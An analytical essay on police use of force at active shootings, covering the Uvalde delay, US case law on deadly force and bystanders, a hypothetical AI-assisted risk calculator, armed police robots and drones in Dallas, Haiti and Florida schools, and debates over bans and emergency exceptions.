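### The delay at Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Officers reached the classrooms within minutes, but he fired at them and they fell back. Police then treated him as a barricaded suspect and took 77 minutes to go in and kill him. Nearly 400 officers eventually responded.

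The US Justice Department's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) called the police response to the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, a failure. It found that the officers had enough people and equipment to keep pushing towards the gunman from the start. Instead they evacuated other classrooms, tried to negotiate, asked for more equipment and searched for keys to a door that was probably unlocked. Nobody took effective command. According to the review, stopping the attacker has to come before everything else, including officers' safety. Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, said that people would have survived if police had followed accepted practice.

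Shortly after noon, a dispatcher said over the radio that a child had called from a room full of victims, but police didn't go in for more than half an hour, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the delay. The Texas Tribune reported in 2023 that some officers told investigators they had been afraid of the gunman's rifle. Their fear was reasonable, but the children faced the same rifle without weapons or body armour. The gunman created the danger, so the officers' duty to go in came from their profession, not from responsibility for the violence.

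Prosecutors charged only two officers. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Pete Arredondo, the school district's former police chief, and Adrian Gonzales, one of the first officers to arrive, for endangering or abandoning children. A jury acquitted Gonzales of all 29 counts in January 2026. Arredondo, who had pleaded not guilty to 10 counts, was still awaiting trial then. In 2023 a Florida jury had also acquitted Scot Peterson, a deputy who stayed outside during the 2018 school shooting in Parkland. These acquittals don't mean that the delays were acceptable, because proving that one officer committed a crime is much harder than establishing that the police response failed.

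### What American constitutional law requires

The US Constitution does not give people a general right to police protection from a private attacker. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had left a young boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was abusing him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated the boy's right to due process by failing to protect him.

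The court reached a similar result in *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). A man in Colorado took his three daughters in violation of a restraining order. Their mother called the police repeatedly, but they did not enforce the order, and he killed the girls. The court held that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce it.

The state does, however, have a duty to protect people in its custody, and many lower courts allow claims against officials who create a danger or make it worse. State laws and police policies can also require more than the Constitution does. But the duty to enter an active shooting is mainly a professional one. An officer who stays outside may lose his job, but the victims' families will usually struggle to win a constitutional claim against him.

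### What an AI-assisted system would recommend

An AI-assisted system built on this view would estimate bystander and officer deaths separately for each option. It would rule out any option that was close to suicidal for officers, but would recommend one that was riskier for them if it spared enough bystanders. It would give every bystander the same weight regardless of nationality, following Margalit and Walzer.

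The system would need a number for "enough", so Kasher and Yadlin's complaint about "some risk" becomes a practical problem. Walzer could leave the decision to officers in the field, but a programmer has to choose a value or ask the police to set one.

If a department set v at 0.5, it would accept up to two expected officer deaths to prevent one expected bystander death. In the invented example, the loss would then be 1.2 for immediate entry (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 1.3 for the armed machine, so the system would select entry. If the department had an unarmed machine, the system would select that instead.

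The screen should show officers the difference in expected deaths between the options as well as the recommendation. Immediate entry would lead to an estimated 0.3 fewer bystander deaths and 0.4 more officer deaths than using the armed machine. Because entry would lead to slightly more deaths overall, the department would have to explain why it still preferred entry. It could point to the officers' duty to accept risk and to the larger number of bystanders the machine would kill. The screen should also show how uncertain the estimates are, since a small error could reverse the recommendation.

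Luban's warning about exaggerated fear suggests that an AI-assisted system should show an officer how likely the gunman is to be behind a door, as well as how dangerous he would be if he were there. If the officer has a 10% chance of meeting the gunman and a 50% chance of being shot if he does, his risk of being shot is 5%. He may be willing to open the door once he knows that.

At Uvalde, such a system could have shown commanders how many people were probably still alive in the classrooms and how the danger they faced compared with the danger to officers. But police had already heard that a child was trapped in a room full of victims, and kept waiting. A recommendation to enter would have helped only if someone in command had been willing to act on it.

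## When a machine takes the officer's place

Some officers at Uvalde held back because they were afraid of the gunman's rifle. Fear would not delay a machine, and nobody dies if the gunman destroys it. If police could send one in at once, they might be able to protect the people inside without asking an officer to risk being shot.

The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser gave a well-known argument for using machines in this way in *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted military aircraft. His *principle of unnecessary risk* says that someone who orders another person to do something worthwhile should not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. For example, if a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a technician can, a commander who sends the technician anyway wrongs him. Strawser thinks the same is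 true of sending a pilot when an uncrewed aircraft could do the job equally well.

This principle applies only when other things are equal and the safer method is not unjust and does not make the world worse, so it is weaker than a rule that puts officers first. In the invented example, the armed machine is safer than immediate entry for officers but not for bystanders, so Strawser's principle does not require police to send it. The unarmed machine that distracts the gunman lowers the danger to both groups. A department that owned one and sent officers in without it would expose them to needless danger, unless setting it up took so long that more people died.

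### Whether a machine can afford to wait

Strawser's argument is about the people giving and taking orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could also be safer for bystanders. A soldier who can't tell whether the man in front of him is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to lose, so it can hold fire until the man's intentions are clear, even if waiting gets it destroyed.

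Arkin also had a low opinion of how soldiers behave under stress. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He proposed autonomous weapons with software that would block unlawful shots. He expected them to behave better than people do, though not perfectly.

A remotely piloted robot has the same advantage of being able to wait as an autonomous one, because its pilot has no need to protect himself either. How much this matters depends on whom the suspect threatens. If he can reach only a robot, police have no reason to shoot on suspicion. But suppose that a real attacker would kill three other people and have a one-in-ten chance of killing the officer in front of him. By the earlier arithmetic, shooting leads to fewer expected deaths once police are about 24% sure that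 the suspect is an attacker if the officer is there, and 25% sure if a robot has replaced him. Replacing the officer changes the decision completely in a standoff, but hardly at all in an active shooting, where delay puts pupils in danger.

Waiting also helps only if the pilot learns something from it. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2016) points out that an officer working through a robot can't look and listen around him as he could in the room. He is more likely to misjudge what is happening, and a weak signal can make this worse. A robot may therefore give a pilot ten more seconds to study a figure whom an officer standing nearby would have recognised at once. A police chief could also remove the benefit of waiting by telling pilots to fire as soon as they see a gun.

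### When the danger to officers is gone

The same safety that makes a robot attractive weakens one of the usual reasons for killing. The argument goes as follows:

1. Police may kill only to stop a serious and imminent threat to someone.
2. In many police shootings, the suspect threatens only the officers who are trying to arrest him.
3. If a machine approaches him and the officers stay out of reach, he no longer threatens them.
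4. Police then need to show that he threatens someone else.
5. If he doesn't, they usually have time to talk to him, wait for him to tire or try something less harmful, so it is easier to require them to capture him alive.

Damage to the robot doesn't justify lethal force the way danger to an officer can. A man who shoots at a machine is destroying city property, and police may not kill someone to save property.

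A police commander could object to the third step that somebody eventually has to handcuff the man, who may shoot whoever tries, so the robot has only postponed the danger. The objection is fair if something forces the police to finish quickly, such as a wounded person lying near the suspect. Otherwise the danger is not imminent, because it arises only when officers choose to approach, and they can wait for hours until he is asleep, out of ammunition or willing to give up.

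Keeping officers out of range can also be hard, because a cordon has to be close enough to stop the man from escaping and a rifle bullet can travel a long way. If officers can't pull back without letting a murderer go free, the robot has not removed the danger to them. The argument is strongest when police have cover, the suspect has no hostages and he can't get out.

Strawser's principle is compatible with this argument. Together they support sending machines to look, talk or distract, and using them to kill only when someone is still in immediate danger. A department that says a robot will keep its officers out of danger cannot fairly cite danger to those officers as its reason for using the robot to kill.

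### Three readings of Dallas

Experts disagreed about how far such reasoning applied to the Dallas robot. Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, told *The Atlantic* in 2016 that once police have grounds to use lethal force, it probably makes no legal difference whether they shoot a man or run him over. Ryan Calo, who teaches law at the University of Washington, also saw little that was legally new, since a person had controlled the robot throughout. He did not think officers had to expose themselves to someone who was still a lethal threat.

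The philosopher Patrick Lin was more troubled that there might have been alternatives to lethal force. A robot that can carry explosives to a gunman can presumably carry something less deadly, and no officer has to stand near him while it takes effect.

Stoughton and Calo argue convincingly that a bomb does not differ in principle from a rifle. A sniper would also have acted from a distance, and few people would have called that a new kind of policing. But they assume that police already had grounds to kill, and Lin partly questions whether police still did. Lin's argument is stronger if the officers under fire could have pulled back and kept the gunman trapped, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether they could have.

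Stanley took a middle position. He accepted that remote killing might be appropriate in extraordinary cases such as the one the Dallas police described, but he was more worried about what would happen in ordinary cases.

### Whether safety leads to overuse

Stanley pictures the possible uses of police robots as a pyramid, with Dallas at the tip and, below it, a much larger number of situations in which police should not use force by remote control. He expects departments to work their way down because robots are getting cheaper and make force easier and less risky for officers. He notes that companies cited the Dallas killing when they tried to sell robots built to be lethal. He thinks the danger is greater with weapons such as Tasers and tear gas, because police believe less is at stake.

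The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a deeper objection to one-sided safety in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He thinks soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong, but only while each side puts the other at risk. In his view, an army that can kill without any danger to itself is no longer fighting a war in the moral sense. It is acting more like a police force, and it has to meet a stricter standard because police may use force only against people who are guilty of something.

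Kahn's argument is about who may be killed, while Stanley predicts how often police will kill. That prediction needs evidence, because police who can act safely might also become more patient, as Arkin hoped.

In the United States, the record does not yet support the strongest version of this argument. Ten years later, Dallas is still the only widely reported case in which American police have killed someone with a robot. One reason may be public opposition, which has made some cities reluctant to arm robots at all. If so, restrictions can work, and we can infer little from the low number about what police would do without them.

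Evidence from Tasers is more useful because police have used them so often. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) examines Chicago after its police department gave Tasers to many more patrol officers in 2010. Officers used Tasers much more and suffered fewer injuries, but the study found no sign that they fired their guns less. This fits Stanley's warning about less-lethal weapons fairly well.

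Researchers have also tested whether drones make the public more willing to support military force. Walsh and Schulzke described hypothetical missions to Americans and found more support for sending drones than for sending ground troops (*Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, 2018). Kreps and Wallace found that support for drone strikes fell when people read criticism that the strikes were illegal (*International Law, Military Effectiveness, and Public Support for Drone Strikes*, 2016).

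Losing a drone may also provoke less anger than losing a pilot. In the war games in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), players whose side lost a drone retaliated less strongly than those whose side lost a crewed aircraft. Similarly, police officers who have just lost a robot may be more careful than officers who have just seen a colleague shot.

All three studies are about military action, and answering a survey or playing a game is very different from ordering a strike. The studies make it plausible that safety lowers resistance to using force, but they can't show how much more often a police department would use it.

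### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti is the main case in which a government has repeatedly used armed drones for policing. Gangs control or influence much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In March 2025, when a coalition of them threatened to take all of it, the prime minister created a task force of Haitian police and staff of Vectus Global, a foreign security company. The task force began attacking gang members with small drones carrying explosives. Operators watch live video from the drones and remotely control both the flight and the weapon.

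The drones have killed far more people than American police robots have. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead include at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to a criminal group, and 17 children. Another 738 people were injured, at least 49 of them reportedly not gang members.

The worst incident for children that Human Rights Watch describes happened on 20 September 2025, when a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang leader was about to hand out presents for his birthday. It killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. Many families in the neighbourhood are so poor that they rely on what the gang distributes. An operator watching a gang leader in such a place should expect children to be near him.

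The case for the drones is serious because gangs murder, rape and kidnap people, and officers could hardly get into their strongholds. In RTVE's *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026), Diego da Rin of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention research organisation, says the government saw explosive drones as a last resort. He accepts that they put the gangs on the defensive. But they also terrified the nearly three million people living in gang-controlled areas, and they did not lead to the recovery of territory.

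There is weak evidence that bystanders may make up a smaller share of casualties in drone attacks than in the government's other operations. They account for about 5% of the dead in the Human Rights Watch figures, counting every child as a bystander. RTVE reports a UN estimate that 16% of all those killed or injured by security forces over nearly the same period had no link to any gang. But the UN figure includes drone attacks as well as ground raids, and both counts of bystanders are minimums. It is also hard to establish who belonged to a gang after an explosion in a district where a gang controls daily life.

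UN counts for 2026 are lower but cover shorter periods. From April to June, explosive drones killed or injured nine people who were not gang members, including six children, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement by the UN office in the country. In the newest count, for July to September, explosive drones killed at least four people, two of them children, and injured ten, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. That report doesn't specify who flew the drones. Some gangs have tried to acquire their own, though Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs used them widely.

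Drones account for only part of the harm. Security operations of every kind killed at least 514 people and injured 235 between July and September, according to Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). Global Issues reports that more than 16% of the victims of such operations were not associated with gangs, which would be about 120 of those killed or injured. In August, at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 died in fighting with security forces after a gang had forced them to join. If Kahn is right that one-sided force requires personal guilt, gang membership alone does not justify it.

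The operators in these attacks are safe, so only a threat to someone else can justify the killing. Police have to show that the person they targeted was about to hurt someone, not only that gangs as a whole threaten others. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos of drones attacking people and vehicles. Some of the people had weapons, but none seemed to be committing violence or posing an imminent threat. Seven videos can't show what happened in all 141 operations, but they suggest that operators were at times hunting gang members rather than stopping attacks.

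Use of the drones also grew quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 29 operations from August to October 2025, then 57 from November to 21 January. This fits Stanley's prediction, although the government was also under growing pressure to drive the gangs back and might have escalated with any weapon it had. Little seems to have restrained the government. In August 2026 the UN had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into casualties from security operations, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026).

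### Drones inside American schools

Justin Marston, a British entrepreneur, watched videos of Ukrainian drones attacking Russian soldiers and thought a nonlethal version might have saved lives at Uvalde. His company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel. Of the systems in use, it is the closest to the unarmed machine in the invented example.

Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 pupils, was the first to install it. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a plan to keep 39 drones, each about the size of a pizza, in bullet-resistant boxes around the building. When a teacher presses an alarm button or uses an app, pilots in Austin fly the drones through the corridors using cameras and detailed maps, and police can watch the video. The pilots find and identify the attacker and decide what to do, so this too is a remote-controlled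 system.

The company aims to respond within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and stop him within 60 (Roebuck, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, 2026). The drones start with sirens and flashing lights and can spray pepper gel. If that fails, they can ram him at 60 to 70 miles an hour (Central Florida Public Media, *Drones vs. active shooter*, 2026).

The drones' main attraction is speed. Marston claims that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, and police take a median of three minutes to arrive. If the drones performed as planned, they would reach many attackers whom officers never encounter. They can also take risks that no officer should. "We don't care if we get shot, we're metal and plastic," the company's chief pilot said, as quoted in Jacobs's *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack*.

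Nobody has yet used the drones during a real attack. The company has trained in empty and simulated buildings. At a demonstration in Deltona, three drones circled a plastic dummy, which couldn't run, hide or shoot back, until an officer tackled it. The gentler tactics may not achieve much, since lights and a siren without smoke helped only slightly in McClurg's virtual-reality experiment. The experiment didn't test pepper gel, which might work as well as smoke if it reached the attacker's eyes, or ramming, which might work better still.

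The drones also can't open closed doors, so a person has to. They can break windows with a lance, but not if the glass has a ballistic film, which some schools add to keep gunmen out. At Uvalde, drones in the corridor might have distracted the gunman before he went into the classrooms. Once he was inside, they would have needed an open door or a breakable window to reach him.

Michael Dorn, a school-safety consultant who testifies as an expert in trials over school shootings, told Blad that the idea was "really impractical". Attackers move quickly, and several teachers often press their alarms at once, so the gunman may be in another part of the building by the time a pilot works out where he is. Dorn would first ask whether a school had taken steps more likely to prevent deaths, such as practising lockdowns and training its staff. Marston agrees that schools need these measures too, and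 compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools install in addition to holding fire drills.

Curtis Lavarello, who heads another consultancy, worries that a pilot might go after a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the gunman, particularly after a false alarm (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, The Spokesman-Review). False alarms could easily be the most common reason for launching the drones, because real attacks on any one school are so rare. A wrong identification would usually do less damage with pepper gel than with a bullet, but a pizza-sized drone hitting a teenager at 60 miles an hour could still injure her badly. Marston acknowledges that the drones could injure bystanders.

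The pilots work for a private company, and Jacobs reports that some are as young as 18. According to Roebuck, they will ask police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. Waiting even a minute would defeat the purpose of reaching the gunman in 15 seconds. Every attack the system is meant to stop is an emergency, so the company's staff will often decide by themselves. A city can discipline an officer who uses force badly, but its control over a contractor's employee in another state depends largely on the contract.

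The pilots are in no danger, so only the danger to people in the school can justify their use of force. A gunman firing at pupils clearly does, and pepper gel is a far smaller harm than the one it might prevent. The case is less clear for smaller threats. Company leaders told Jacobs that the drones would activate only for active shooters, but The Spokesman-Review reports that Marston thinks they could also respond if a pupil drew a knife in a fight. A knife can kill, so this may be reasonable, but it is also a step down Stanley's pyramid before the system has been used against a gunman. Stanley told Jacobs that force will be overused when someone can apply it from a distant office at no risk to themselves.

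Axon, which makes the Taser, had already given up a similar plan in 2022. It halted work on Taser-armed drones after a mass resignation from its ethics board, whose members feared that the drones would stun innocent pupils or be taken over by hackers.

Cost is another objection. Florida paid $557,000 to try the system at three schools and has approved another $564,000 for the following school year. Georgia is paying for five schools, and a school in Colorado is paying for its own. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland and now runs the gun-control group March for Our Lives, would rather officials spend the money on preventing attacks. By October 2026, several of the chosen schools still had no working system, according to Roebuck.

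Florida plans to judge its trial by counting violent incidents, measuring response times and asking parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. The trial covers only three schools and there may be no shootings, so the incident count will show very little about whether the drones save lives. Response times would be more informative if the state measured them in unannounced drills with closed doors, several alarms at once and plain-clothes officers in the corridors, and also recorded how often the pilots went after the wrong person.

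## Police rules: deadly force, bans on armed robots and emergency exceptions

The main rules on when American police may kill already apply to a bomb on a robot as well as to an officer's pistol. People who want to ban armed robots think these rules are too weak for machines. Others would allow armed robots in emergencies, so when police could use them would depend largely on how lawmakers define an emergency.

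### When police may use deadly force

In 1974 a Memphis officer shot and killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to get away from a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill someone just to stop him escaping. They need probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to officers or others, and they should warn him first if they can.

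*Graham v. Connor* (1989) covers all force that police use in an arrest or a stop. An officer became suspicious when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. Police then injured Graham while he was having an insulin reaction. The court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the point of view of an officer at the scene, without hindsight. Judges consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or running away.

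In both cases the court treated a threat to others as equivalent to a threat to officers, so either can justify deadly force. The court went further in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about a Georgia deputy who rammed a speeding driver's car to end a chase and left the driver paralysed. The judges considered how many people were in danger and who was to blame. The driver had chosen to flee, while the pedestrians and other motorists had done nothing wrong, so the deputy could put the driver at risk to protect them. This resembles a utilitarian calculation that gives less weight to harm to the attacker.

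*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) affects how courts would judge a long siege. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over toll violations. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and fired about two seconds later, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only the moment when the officer was clinging to the moving car. The Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider everything that led up to the shooting, but did not decide whether an officer can justify force by a danger he created himself. If police kill a trapped gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, a court would now have to look at the hours before the explosion as well as the last few seconds.

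*Garner* requires police to have probable cause to believe that someone is a threat, but they don't have to be certain. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to define probable cause as a percentage. It upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car where police had found cocaine, although none of them had said whose it was. A wrongful arrest, unlike a killing, can be ended by releasing the person. If software rates someone as 30% likely to be the gunman, an officer can't determine from that number alone whether he may legally shoot. A court would also consider what the officer saw for himself.

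The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) are stricter than American law, though they are guidance and not a treaty. Under the principles, police may fire at people only for a few grave reasons, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. American courts generally don't require police to choose the least harmful method, as long as the one they chose was reasonable. If police sent a robot with a bomb to a trapped gunman when it could have carried tear gas, they would have to explain that choice under the UN principles. An American court could treat the tear gas option as just one of the circumstances in deciding whether the bomb was reasonable.

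Under the principles, governments should also evaluate less-lethal weapons carefully to reduce the danger to "uninvolved persons", and police may skip the usual warning if giving it would put other people at serious risk.

### Why bystanders often have a weaker legal claim

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, on which *Garner* and *Graham* rest, prohibits unreasonable "seizures". In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court held that police seize someone only when they stop him by means they intended to use for that purpose. Police who shoot a gunman have therefore seized him, but they usually have not seized a bystander whom they hit by accident.

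In *Landol-Rivera v. Cruz Cosme* (1990), a robber fled in a car with a hostage, and police fired at the car and hit the hostage. A federal appeals court ruled that the police had not seized the hostage, because they were trying to stop the robber.

The distinction can produce strange results. Suppose an officer shoots a shop customer whom software has labelled as the gunman, and the bullet goes through him and hits a woman behind him. The customer can sue under the Fourth Amendment because the officer meant to stop him, even though he was the wrong man. The woman probably can't, although she is just as innocent.

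The attacker can't easily make the argument on a bystander's behalf either. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), police fired 15 shots at a fleeing car, and both the driver and his passenger died. The driver's daughter argued that the danger to the passenger made the shooting less reasonable. The Supreme Court ruled that the passenger's presence could not strengthen the driver's rights. It noted that lower courts disagreed about whether such a passenger has a claim of her own, and left the question open. Police can therefore cite danger to bystanders to help justify a shooting, but the danger that the shooting itself poses to bystanders may count for little.

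A bystander can still claim that police violated her right to due process. In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), which involved a 16-year-old who died in a police chase, the Supreme Court required conduct that "shocks the conscience". In a fast-moving emergency, she must prove that officers intended some harm unrelated to making the arrest, which is very hard. Officers who have time to think may have to meet a higher standard, so a hostage injured by a robot after a long siege might have a better chance than one hit by an officer's stray bullet. But the officers could claim *qualified immunity*, which protects them unless earlier cases had clearly established that what they did was unlawful, and hardly any earlier cases involve armed robots.

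State negligence law may give a bystander another way to sue, though many states limit claims against the police. Like the doctrine of double effect, the constitutional rules depend on whom the officer intended to harm. But when courts apply the due process test to an emergency, they barely consider whether the harm to a bystander was proportionate.

### The right to have a person decide

Some critics of armed machines care more about who decides to kill than about who can sue afterwards. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016), he argues from the right to life, which prohibits arbitrary killing. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is necessary in the particular case. The people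 who program and activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly whom it will attack, so nobody has made that decision about the person who dies. Heyns also thinks such a killing violates human dignity, because the victim is only a target in the machine's data and can't appeal to anyone's mercy.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. He compares this to a trial, where a court can't leave its verdict to a machine because the defendant is entitled to have a person weigh the evidence and take responsibility for the result. In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), he applies the argument to the police. A robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but the law also requires an officer to judge what someone intends and how dangerous they are, which Asaro thinks is much harder to program.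 Software has improved greatly since 2016, which weakens this practical argument, but his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how accurate the software is.

A hostage might reasonably object that her life matters more than how the gunman dies. Heyns and Asaro would have to maintain that the gunman's right to a human decision comes first, even if only an autonomous weapon could save her. Their argument is more persuasive when the machine targets the wrong person. For example, a security guard who drops his gun and shouts that he works there needs someone who can understand and believe him.

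Neither argument shows that using the Dallas robot was wrong, because people decided to use it and knew whom they were killing. A ban on remote-controlled robots therefore needs other reasons. Both arguments rule out autonomous weapons, and they raise doubts about an AI-assisted system if the officer has no time to check its advice before approving it.

### The case for a ban without exceptions

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, has drafted model rules for police robots. The rules would prohibit police from arming robots against people, using them in any way that is reasonably likely to injure someone, or using them to physically threaten someone. The ban covers pepper spray and Tasers as well as bombs and guns, and it has no exception for active shooters.

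The centre acknowledges that supporters of armed robots usually describe an emergency in which only a robot could prevent deaths. It still supports a moratorium, arguing that American police have too little oversight and too much protection from lawsuits to be trusted with these weapons yet, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. It also mentions that a weapon could misfire and injure innocent people, or that someone could hack it.

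The first reason also applies to an emergency exception. The police would decide whether there was an emergency, often using information that nobody else had, and the Dallas case shows how hard it can be to check their account later. Qualified immunity would make it even harder for a court to correct them.

The rules are meant to be temporary. The Policing Project suggests that a task force could study armed robots, consult the people most likely to face them, and propose standards. The task force might also recommend removing immunity when reckless or negligent use injures someone. A bystander who can't bring a Fourth Amendment claim would benefit more from that change than from a stricter definition of an emergency.

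The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants a permanent ban. In a 2022 post it shared Stanley's worry about overuse. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026), Matthew Guariglia argues that a good law would cover both drones and ground robots, prohibit less-lethal as well as lethal force, and stop cities from buying armed machines. The ban on buying is important because an emergency exception is useful only to a department that already has an armed robot and officers trained to use it, and that department would have the robot on ordinary days too.

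EFF also points out that a gunman who shoots at a small drone, even an unarmed one, may hit people running away behind it. In the invented example, using the unarmed machine reduced expected bystander deaths by only 0.1 compared with immediate entry, and shots aimed at it could easily cancel that reduction.

The Policing Project's rules could also prevent police from using such a machine. Under these rules, a robot should not intentionally obstruct anyone's movement, except in search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. In McClurg's experiment, the robot drove into the gunman's path. A department following the rules might have to use the lights, siren and smoke without blocking him. An exception for unarmed machines that obstruct an active shooter would permit this tactic without allowing armed robots.

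### The case for an emergency exception

In *State your case*, a 2022 debate on lethal robots held by Police1, a news site for officers, Dudley and Shults argued for sides that the editors had assigned at random. Jim Dudley, a retired deputy chief of the San Francisco police, supported the robots and wrote that he agreed with the city's decision to allow them. He accepted that officers should go towards an active shooter, but said that in extreme cases they can't reach him, and medics can't reach the wounded, some of whom bleed to death. Dudley thought the police should not have to stand by while this happens.

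Dudley's main example was the 2017 attack in Las Vegas, where a man fired from a hotel room at a music festival below and killed 60 people. The attack shows how many people one gunman can kill from a place that is hard to reach, but a robot would probably have arrived after the shooting ended. The man fired for about ten minutes and killed himself before police entered his room about an hour later, and Dudley admits that setting up a robot would take as long as calling out a tactical team. An explosion could also have killed guests in neighboring rooms.

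Dudley's second example, the North Hollywood bank robbery of 1997, is more persuasive. Two men in body armour fired automatic weapons at police and civilians for more than 40 minutes. A robot might have arrived in time to help, but the police would also have had to keep bystanders away from whatever it carried.

Joel Shults, a retired Colorado police chief, argued the other side. He agreed that police plans for active shooters should include remote options, but he too feared that officers would get used to killing by robot. He also recalled an earlier attempt to end a siege from a distance, in 1985, when Philadelphia police dropped a bomb from a helicopter on a house. Eleven people inside died, and the fire destroyed 61 homes, including those of neighbours who had nothing to do with the dispute.

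Shults also asked whether, once a department owns an armed robot, courts and the public will blame officers who shoot someone themselves instead of using it. If the robot is less dangerous to bystanders, such criticism might be fair. But it could also push commanders to use the robot whenever they have one, to avoid explaining why they didn't.

Other officials defend less-lethal robots. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a ban in California in 2024, he wrote that police sometimes use robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open or to protect officers (Police Magazine, 2024). In 2026 Senator Jim Justice introduced a federal bill to test police drones with non-lethal devices in active-shooter and hostage emergencies. In announcing the bill, his office emphasised officers' safety.

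Tear gas is much less likely than a bomb to kill a hostage, so less-lethal robots are easier to defend in any single case, but Stanley's warning about overuse applies to them most. Some sieges need no weapon. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes how the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded man in 2016, the year of the Dallas killing.

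Even under a ban, a chief could break the law and use a robot to save lives in an exceptional case. The chief could then defend the decision in court, and prosecutors or jurors might be lenient. Supporters of an exception can reply that a chief who acted rightly should not have to risk prison, and that many chiefs would obey the law and let people die. Whether a ban should include an exception depends partly on how often such cases arise. Dallas is the only one on record, so a ban would probably lead to few deaths, but one attack on the scale of Las Vegas could change that if police had a robot that arrived in time.

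### San Francisco and Oakland

In 2022 a new California law required cities to set policies on military-grade equipment. San Francisco's police asked the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for permission to kill people with robots when there was an "imminent" risk of death and no better option. The police had 12 working robots that could carry explosives, according to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023).

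The request was presented as an emergency exception, but its conditions were not much stricter than those for any police shooting. The draft covered danger to officers as well as to the public, so police could have used a robot against someone who threatened only the officers surrounding him. According to Dudley and Shults, the main extra safeguard was that only the department's first or second in command could authorise the robot's use. A narrower exception would have required a threat to someone who could not withdraw, and a check that no bystanders were within range of the explosion.

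The supervisors approved the policy in the first of two votes in late November. After a week of protest, including a letter from 51 organisations, they reversed their decision on 6 December and sent the policy back to committee. Carpenter reports that opponents said the policy would lead to unnecessary violence, particularly against Black and Hispanic residents, whom police already shot at higher rates. The police replied that the argument about killer robots had distracted people from the problem of stopping mass shootings.

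Police in nearby Oakland had discussed fitting their robots with a device that could fire shotgun rounds. They dropped the idea that same autumn after a public outcry.

San Francisco's reversal concerned robots, but its police now also use drones. Lipton and Hussain (2026) write in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the department began using drones regularly two years ago and has expanded their use faster than its written policy. This supports Guariglia's view that a law should cover both robots and drones.

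### The New Orleans drone manual

New Orleans changed its rule twice within a few weeks. From February 2024 its police manual banned weapons of any kind on drones. A version dated 21 June 2026 allowed them with written approval from the police superintendent. A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the change and began calling city council members. The version dated 1 July prohibits "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind", according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. The police said the June text was only a draft for review and that they would not arm drones.

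The exception in the June draft, published as the New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)*, named the person who could approve a weapon but gave no conditions for approving or firing it. It did not require an emergency or a check for bystanders. Another clause allowed officers to depart from the manual's procedures when necessary in an emergency, or with a captain's approval. Such a clause can weaken even a flat ban unless the manual makes clear that it does not apply to weapons.

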